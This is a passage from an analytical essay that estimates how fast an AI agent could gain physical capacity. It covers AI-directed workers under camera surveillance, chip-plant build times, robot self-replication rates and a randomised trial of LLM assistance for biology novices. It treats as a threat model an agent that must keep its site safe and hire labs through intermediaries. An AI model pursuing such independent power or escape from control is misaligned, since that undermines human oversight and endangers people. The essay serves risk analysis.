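Together these make 12, which they round to about 10. They call the note rough and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

The third factor would not help a lone agent much, because it requires AI to have already taken over office work throughout the economy. Without that factor, the estimate falls to about 6. Some of the remaining gain may also be unachievable. The best bricklayer may be fast because of strength and years of practice, which an earpiece cannot supply. Workers would also have to accept constant surveillance. Even with cameras, an AI manager can fail to correct poor work, as happened with Andon Labs' employees.

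Even a sixfold gain would not make a chip plant six times faster to build, because some of the time is spent waiting. Suppose a 30-month project includes eight months of unavoidable waiting for tools and permits. If the other 22 months went six times faster, the project would still take about 12 months. That would be a large improvement, but the agent would have to keep the site safe for a year before it could begin to raise output.

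Robots could eventually remove the need for workers' consent. The world's robot population most recently doubled in six years. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that, with today's physical technology and abundant AI labour, robots building more robots could double their number in about a year. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times of a week. But the first robot factories would need chips, power and buildings, so an agent would have to get through a period of slow growth before its robots could multiply this quickly.

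### A trial of AI advice in a laboratory

A randomised trial partly tests whether AI advice makes people better at physical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on a series of biological tasks without human guidance. Of the 153 participants, 77 could use leading AI models and the internet, while the other 76 had the internet without AI.

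Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the other group (6.6 percent). The difference is well within what chance could produce, so the trial found no evidence that AI helped people finish the sequence.

Other results favored the group with AI, which had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the results after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62 times, which includes both a moderate decrease and a large increase. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they did not finish.

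So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Because success was so rare without AI, the researchers put their chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success at about 36 percent. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the others to complete the sequence.

The trial is still evidence against the assumption that people can easily put a model's knowledge into practice. The models did very well on written biology tests, yet participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Some physical skills are hard to put into words. Participants may also have been unable to tell when the advice was wrong, and models often gave incorrect answers on one of the harder tasks.

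The study is a weaker test of what Davidson and Hadshar propose. The participants decided when to ask for help, and 40 percent of those with AI never showed a model a picture of their work. Nobody wore a camera that would let an AI notice a mistake and interrupt. The models also dated from mid-2025, and later ones may give much better advice.

The researchers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, which an agent would have to obtain through other people. But a rich agent would have little reason to hire novices, because it could pay an established laboratory whose staff already knew how to do the work, if the laboratory accepted both the client and the project.
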